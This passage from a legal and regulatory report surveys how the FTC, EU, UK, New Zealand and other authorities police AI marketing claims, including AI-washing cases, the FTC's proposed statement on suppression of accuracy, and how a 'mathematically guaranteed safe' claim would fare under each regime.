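On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The original complaint accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive others. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC objected that the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers would do so. It argued that under that theory, a company that makes pencils or printers could be liable for what people write or print with them.

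This reasoning doesn't help a company that makes unsupported claims about its own product. The FTC wrote in the same order that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. In May 2026 it announced settlements with CMG Media and two smaller companies over "Active Listening", a supposed AI tool for targeting ads based on conversations near people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the companies had no such tool and were reselling email lists. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), which counts this as the FTC's thirteenth AI washing case since 2024.

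*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) also describes cases against Air AI and FBA Machine, which allegedly used AI to sell false promises of income.

#### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to propose a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers (FTC, 2026). The FTC reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate and useful answers the technology allows. A company that instead trains its model to pursue an undisclosed ideological aim may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC gives Colorado's AI law as an example and suggests that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

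Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that ordinary hallucinations generally don't raise the same concern, because they result from the limits of the technology. But DiResta notes that a company may still deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely inaccurate answers are, which is the part of the proposal most relevant to advertised error rates. A company could avoid liability for steering by disclosing it, but disclosure in fine print or terms of service wouldn't be enough.

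The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their *Comments* (2026) argues that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Developers choose what a model learns and how it answers, and the groups regard these as editorial choices, like a newspaper's. They warn that if the FTC can decide which answers are accurate enough, a future commission with different politics could apply the same power to answers about vaccines or climate science. They also argue that the FTC can't override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal is vague enough for officials to pressure companies informally.

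The groups also argue that the word "accuracy" makes no sense for a language model's behavior as a whole. The word has a clear meaning for a medical classifier with labeled test cases, and a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But when a company advertises a chatbot as "99% accurate", the figure has no clear meaning unless the company specifies which questions it asked and how it graded the answers.

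The groups accept that the FTC may police marketing claims. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers instead. The dispute therefore barely affects a case like Workado's, in which a company chose a number and allegedly couldn't support it.

The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal without an effective date, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would have limited force, since policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

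### States, the advertising industry and the SEC

State attorneys general can act without an AI-specific law by using their own states' laws against deception, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that states are paying particular attention to AI products marketed as replacements for licensed professionals such as lawyers and doctors. Its main example is Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI. A vendor that advertises a legal or medical assistant as "provably accurate" should expect the same attention.

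The advertising industry also reviews claims through the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of BBB National Programs. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes three NAD cases. NAD questioned Apple's use of "Available Now" for AI features it hadn't released, and a Google video that implied smoother performance than its Gemini model might consistently deliver. It also found that Microsoft had supported productivity claims for its Copilot assistant with users' perceptions instead of objective data.

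In the Microsoft case, as is common, the property measured differed from the one advertised. People may feel more productive without finishing more work.

NAD's decisions don't have the force of law, but Fleischaker (2026) points out in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that they create a public record regulators and opposing lawyers can use. A favorable decision doesn't protect a company from the FTC, which said in its 1984 statement that it judges each case independently.

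The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers statements to investors, so a company that repeats "mathematically guaranteed" in an investor presentation is subject to a second regulator. Fleischaker reports that the SEC began bringing AI washing cases in 2024, against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI, and has since made such misrepresentations an enforcement priority. Its 2025 complaint against Nate's former chief executive, described in the first section, is another AI washing case. Federal prosecutors in New York have also brought criminal charges against two executives over alleged lies about their companies' AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

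### What protects a business buyer

Section 5 of the FTC Act also protects the hospitals, law firms and banks that buy most of the products in the earlier sections. DLA Piper found that, as of May 2026, seven of the FTC's eight most recent AI washing cases involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker writes that the same standards of deception and substantiation apply even when the buyer is a sophisticated company.

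Getting money back is harder, because customers can't sue under Section 5 and the FTC has limited power to obtain refunds. In his statement on Evolv, Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ended the agency's main shortcut for recovering money. The provision it had used in federal court allows only orders about present and future conduct. The FTC can still take a longer route. According to DLA Piper, without a settlement in the CMG case, the FTC would have had to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court.

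The Evolv order shows how narrow the relief can be. Certain schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 and owe no further fees, but they got no refund of fees already paid. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. The order includes no reason for this, but those schools presumably had a better chance to see how the scanners performed. A pilot may therefore weaken a buyer's later complaint about the advertising. It is still worth running, because a buyer who discovers the problem during the pilot can decline to sign.

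Contract law may offer more. Ferguson notes that when a material misrepresentation persuades someone to sign a contract, that person can cancel it and recover what they paid, even if the contract doesn't mention this right. The buyer would have to show what the vendor claimed and that the claim mattered. The dated copy of the product page, saved in the first step of the audit in the second section, is useful evidence of both. The vendor may reply that the buyer agreed in the contract not to rely on statements made outside it, which is another reason to ask for a warranty.

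### Has any case turned on a theorem's assumptions?

None of the cases in DiResta's August 2026 survey, or in the reviews by DLA Piper and Fleischaker, depended on whether a product met a theorem's assumptions. The cases concern unsupported rates, missing capabilities and promised income. These reviews are selective, so they could have missed a smaller lawsuit. The FTC also said in 1984 that it would rarely make substantiation investigations public before completing them, so it could be examining such a claim without the public knowing.

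The FTC's case against Workado is the closest match. Workado's tool was trained on academic writing, but the company sold it for marketing content. If Workado had used conformal prediction to calculate its 98 percent figure from academic texts, the theorem would still have been correct, but its assumption of exchangeability would have been false for marketing content. The FTC's complaint would have needed few changes, because it already alleged that the evidence came from the wrong kind of text.

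In a case about a claim backed by a theorem, the vendor's best defense would be that its customers know every mathematical guarantee has assumptions. That defense is plausible for a cryptography library sold to cryptographers but much weaker for a chatbot sold to hospital managers, especially if the assumptions appear only in a technical paper. According to the 1984 statement, the FTC can use customer surveys and expert testimony to determine what support people expect for a claim. The first such case may therefore depend less on the proof than on what buyers thought "mathematically guaranteed" meant.

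## What do regulators outside the United States require?

A US company that advertises its AI to people in France has to follow EU consumer law as well as the FTC's rules. The main EU law on such advertising, Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices, covers any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even from abroad. It has no special rule for AI or mathematical claims, so a guarantee falls under its general ban on misleading practices.

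### What counts as misleading in the EU

Under Article 6 of the Directive, an advertisement is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to change a decision such as whether to buy. An advertisement can break this rule even if every word in it is true. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as a product's risks, the results people can expect from it or the results of tests. Article 7 prohibits companies from leaving out, hiding or blurring information that the average consumer needs for such a decision.

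The maker of the hypothetical tax assistant in the first section would probably break both articles if it sold the product to consumers. The 99 percent figure misleads customers about the results, and the product page doesn't mention the filter that withholds doubtful answers.

The Directive allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally, much as US law allows puffery. Since 27 September 2026, an amendment has banned generic environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance. The Directive has no similar rule for "safe", so an authority has to work out what consumers would take the word to mean.

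Under Article 12, a court or authority can require the trader to supply evidence for a factual claim if that seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the evidence is missing or too weak, it can treat the claim as inaccurate. The authority can therefore ask a vendor for the proof of its theorem and for evidence that the product meets the assumptions, without having to find a flaw in the theorem itself.

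Article 12 is slightly less strict than the US rule because it doesn't expressly require the trader to have had the evidence when the claim appeared. The authority must also consider the trader's legitimate interests. The maker of a jailbreak filter could cite those interests to argue against publishing its collection of working jailbreaks, but it would have a much weaker argument for withholding the number of attacks it tested.

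The Directive protects only consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their work. Hospitals and law firms have to rely on Directive 2006/114/EC, which covers misleading advertising to businesses and gives authorities a similar power to demand evidence.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 Directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would turn the Directive's substance into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 sets of national rules. It would keep the bans on misleading actions and omissions and add rules on manipulative interfaces, influencers, personalization, addictive design, prices, contracts and practices that push people to spend more. The Commission's list of new subjects does not include claims about how well a product works, so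 these would stay under the existing bans.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the proposed Act's name a misnomer because it covers shops as well as websites. But it would apply only to dealings between businesses and consumers, so hospitals and law firms would gain nothing from it.

The biggest change for a vendor would be in enforcement, which national authorities now handle. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could investigate some infringements that affect much of the EU and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. When national authorities cooperate on a case, the maximum fine in each country would have to be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €1 billion in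 worldwide turnover and €100 million in those countries, the Commission's maximum fine would be €60 million, and the national maximum would be at least €4 million.

Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a decision the law protects. If a false safety claim persuaded people to keep using a free chatbot, the company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had bought anything.

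The Commission could also add manipulative interface designs to a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Sibony and colleagues argue that this power should extend to the whole blacklist, not just to digital practices. The Commission could then, for example, ban advertising a "mathematical guarantee" without stating its assumptions, which would otherwise probably need new legislation.

The burden of proof could change too. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's commentary written before the proposal, reports that the Commission had asked for views on reversing the burden when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting evidence of wrongdoing. AI products fit that description well because the vendor has the test data and the model. The Commission's explanatory memorandum doesn't list a reversal among the new subjects, but it does mention unspecified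 "horizontal measures", so vendors should read the articles on enforcement before assuming that Article 12 will remain unchanged.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Declared accuracy under the AI Act

The 2005 Directive applies once a company makes a claim, but the EU's AI Act requires some companies to state a figure. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider (usually the developer) must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For example, a provider whose error rate holds only for English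 text would have to say so.

Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mostly on what it is for. An AI that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but a chatbot that explains the leave policy probably isn't. The list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not legal research tools for law firms. Article 15 would therefore not apply to many of the products in this report.

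The article sets no minimum percentage and doesn't prescribe a metric, so a provider can still choose a flattering one. In the test of AWS's answer checker described earlier, the same decisions scored 99.4 percent on one measure and 42 percent on another. But because the provider has to name its metric, the buyer can look it up and compare the declared figure with the one on the product page.

These duties don't apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a buyer who wants the declaration must ask for it in the contract.

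#### Does any standard settle what "robust" means?

"Robustness" has a broader meaning in the AI Act than in research on certifying image classifiers. In Article 15 it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Adversarial examples are covered separately, in the paragraph on cybersecurity. A certified radius could help to show that a system resists certain attacks, but not that it copes with a broken sensor or a badly filled-in form. The article mentions redundancy, such as backup systems, as one way to achieve robustness. A vendor that runs several models could cite this, but would still have to show that they don't all fail together.

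Harmonized standards are supposed to fill in the details. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including the kind of proof that interval methods produce. But following an ISO standard doesn't by itself create the legal presumption, and it doesn't mean that the network passed for a useful range of inputs. If a vendor cites the standard, the buyer should ask which property the vendor checked, over what range, and whether the Official Journal lists the standard for Article 15.

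### Advertising rules in the United Kingdom

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, judges UK advertisements against a code written by its sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It also covers advertising aimed at businesses. The ASA's *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024) reviewed about 16,000 online advertisements that mentioned AI and found that 68 percent were for business products. One promised "The predictive power to stop adversarial AI attacks in real time". An auditor would want to see a threat model for that claim.

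In August 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, its guidance on advertisements for AI assistants. The ASA's code covers only advertisements, so the ASA can't comment on what an AI product does, but it can ask whether the advertiser has evidence. In the guidance's example, an advertisement claims that an assistant can work out the nutritional content of a meal from a photo. If the company can't show that the AI is accurate, the ASA could find the advertisement misleading, or even irresponsible if people ate badly as a result.

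The guidance allows some puffery. The ASA once accepted a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems", and it suggests that vague promises about productivity may also be acceptable. It is much stricter about health, recommending that companies avoid implying that an AI can replace a qualified therapist and strongly discouraging claims that AI therapy apps are suitable in a crisis.

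Two points in the ASA's older advice on AI products in general, *AI as a marketing term*, fit mathematical claims even better. The first is that if a claim holds only for certain users or in certain circumstances, the advertisement is likely to mislead unless it makes this clear. This comes close to requiring advertisements to state a claim's assumptions. The second is that companies "cannot just blame a third-party developer" when a product doesn't work as promised, or use not knowing how to test it as an excuse. A vendor that borrows a theorem from a university is in the same position.

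#### What happened when the ASA asked for evidence

The ASA's rulings on AI performance have so far involved claims much simpler than a mathematical guarantee. In 2023 it investigated an Instagram advertisement for the photo app Pixelup that showed a very blurry portrait next to a sharp one, with the caption "Enhance your Photos with AI". The ASA expected evidence that the blurry photo was a genuine original, that the app alone had produced the sharp one, and that customers could get similar results. The advertiser supplied none, and the ASA found that the advertisement exaggerated what the app could do.

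Those three questions also apply to an error rate. An auditor needs to know whether the test cases were real, whether the product produced the results without human help, and whether customers' cases resemble the test cases. The third question is an informal version of the exchangeability assumption.

In 2026 the ASA ruled on Maxxing, an app that claimed to scan people's faces and build a plan to make them more attractive. One advertisement promised "NEVER look unattractive again". The company didn't answer the ASA's letters, and the ASA found the advertisements misleading because it had seen no evidence that the before-and-after pictures were genuine or typical. The ASA had identified the advertisements by using its own AI to search for likely violations, as part of a wider project on AI products. In a case that didn't concern AI, the ASA (2026) ruled against a phone app advertised as a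 blood pressure monitor, although its maker said the app couldn't measure blood pressure.

The Pixelup and Maxxing cases were easy for the ASA because the companies sent no evidence, so it didn't have to decide how good the evidence must be. That would be the hard question if a vendor replied with a 40-page proof.

The ASA also cannot fine anyone. It normally tells the company not to run the advertisement again, and relies on publicity and the cooperation of websites and publishers. Young (2026), in *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules*, reports that CAP had no power to judge advertisements itself and have them pulled from Facebook. The case, brought by a tax firm, concerned CAP rather than the ASA, but other advertisers will probably try to use it.

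#### The regulator that can fine

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces UK consumer law, including its ban on misleading practices. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company broke that law without first going to court, and to fine the company up to 10 percent of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

On 15 April 2026, the CMA announced its first such fine. It ordered the AA, which owns two driving schools, to pay £4.2 million for leaving a £3 booking fee out of its advertised prices. The AA also had to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, or about £9 each. It admitted the breach and got a 40 percent discount on the fine. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a regulator can get refunds directly, which the FTC now finds difficult.

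The CMA can also penalize a company that doesn't cooperate. *Car park operator gets a ticket*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes a £473,000 fine against Euro Car Parks, reportedly for not answering a request for information. As far as CMS could tell, the CMA hadn't opened an investigation into whether the company had broken consumer law. Euro Car Parks has appealed. An AI vendor that ignored the CMA's questions about its test data could face the same kind of fine before anyone had checked the mathematics behind its claims.

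### New Zealand, Australia and Canada

On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance on AI under the existing Fair Trading Act. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), companies need reasonable grounds for any claim about a product and must not overstate what their AI can do. The Commission says it looks at how AI systems affect consumers, competition and markets, and doesn't regulate the systems themselves.

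The Commission's guidance warns that "AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true." The warning was meant for businesses that use chatbots to write their advertisements, but it is also relevant to vendors that use one AI model to grade another and advertise the score.

The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000, but each breach can carry its own penalty. In August 2026 a court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1.104 million for conduct that included staff posting reviews without disclosing where they worked.

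Australia and Canada cover this kind of claim in their general consumer laws. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to produce material that could support a claim. Canada's Competition Act covers any "guarantee of the performance" of a product and requires an "adequate and proper test". The company has the burden of proving that test, so a vendor with a correct theorem but no testing would have trouble complying.

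Fernandes and colleagues surveyed the law on AI washing in Australia and New Zealand, Brazil, China, Europe and the United States, and in March 2026 they reported no groundbreaking court decisions. They concluded that existing laws were generally adequate and that no new ones were needed. That seems right for a product advertised as AI that contains none. Nobody has yet shown that the same laws work well when a safety claim rests on a genuine theorem with a false assumption, since the regulator then needs someone who can read the proof.

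### "Mathematically guaranteed safe" in five regimes

The regimes differ in who has to prove a claim, whether they protect business buyers, and what the authority can examine.

| Regime | Who has to prove the claim? | Does it protect business buyers? | What can the authority examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2005/29/EC | The trader, if a court or authority asks | No (a separate directive does) | The advertisement, the evidence and the product |
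| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider, which must document that it complies | Yes | The system, its data and sometimes its source code |
| UK advertising code (ASA) | The advertiser, before publishing | Yes | The advertisement and the evidence |
| UK consumer law (CMA) | The CMA must establish a breach, but can demand information | No (separate regulations do) | The company's conduct and records |
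| New Zealand Fair Trading Act | The company needs reasonable grounds when it makes the claim | Yes, though businesses can sometimes contract out | The claim, the grounds for it and its effect on customers |

The first row includes the product because EU rules on cooperation between consumer authorities require each country to let its authority buy products, under a false name if necessary, and test them. An official could open an ordinary chatbot account and try to jailbreak the chatbot.

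Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical jailbreak filter sells a chatbot as "mathematically guaranteed safe", but the vendor's theorem covers only attacks like the ones it collected. Defending the slogan as puffery would probably fail for the same reason as in the US, since "mathematically guaranteed" implies to customers that a proof exists.

The ASA would ask for the proof, evidence for its assumptions and an explanation of why the advertisement left those assumptions out, and wouldn't need to test any jailbreaks itself. The vendor would probably lose, because customers will take "safe" to cover much more than one kind of attack. New Zealand's Commerce Commission could reach the same result by asking what reasonable grounds the vendor had for the claim, and could seek a penalty in court.

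An EU authority could demand the same documents or test the chatbot, and one successful jailbreak could refute the slogan. The vendor could reply that the theorem allows a small failure rate, but it would then be admitting that the advertisement promised more than the theorem proves.

If the vendor sold the chatbot only to hospitals, the 2005 Directive would no longer apply, but the ASA's code and New Zealand's law still could. The AI Act's accuracy duties probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot, even after they take effect. But if the vendor adapted the chatbot to screen job applicants, the provider would have to state its accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions. Calling it "safe" wouldn't meet that requirement, because "safe" isn't a metric.
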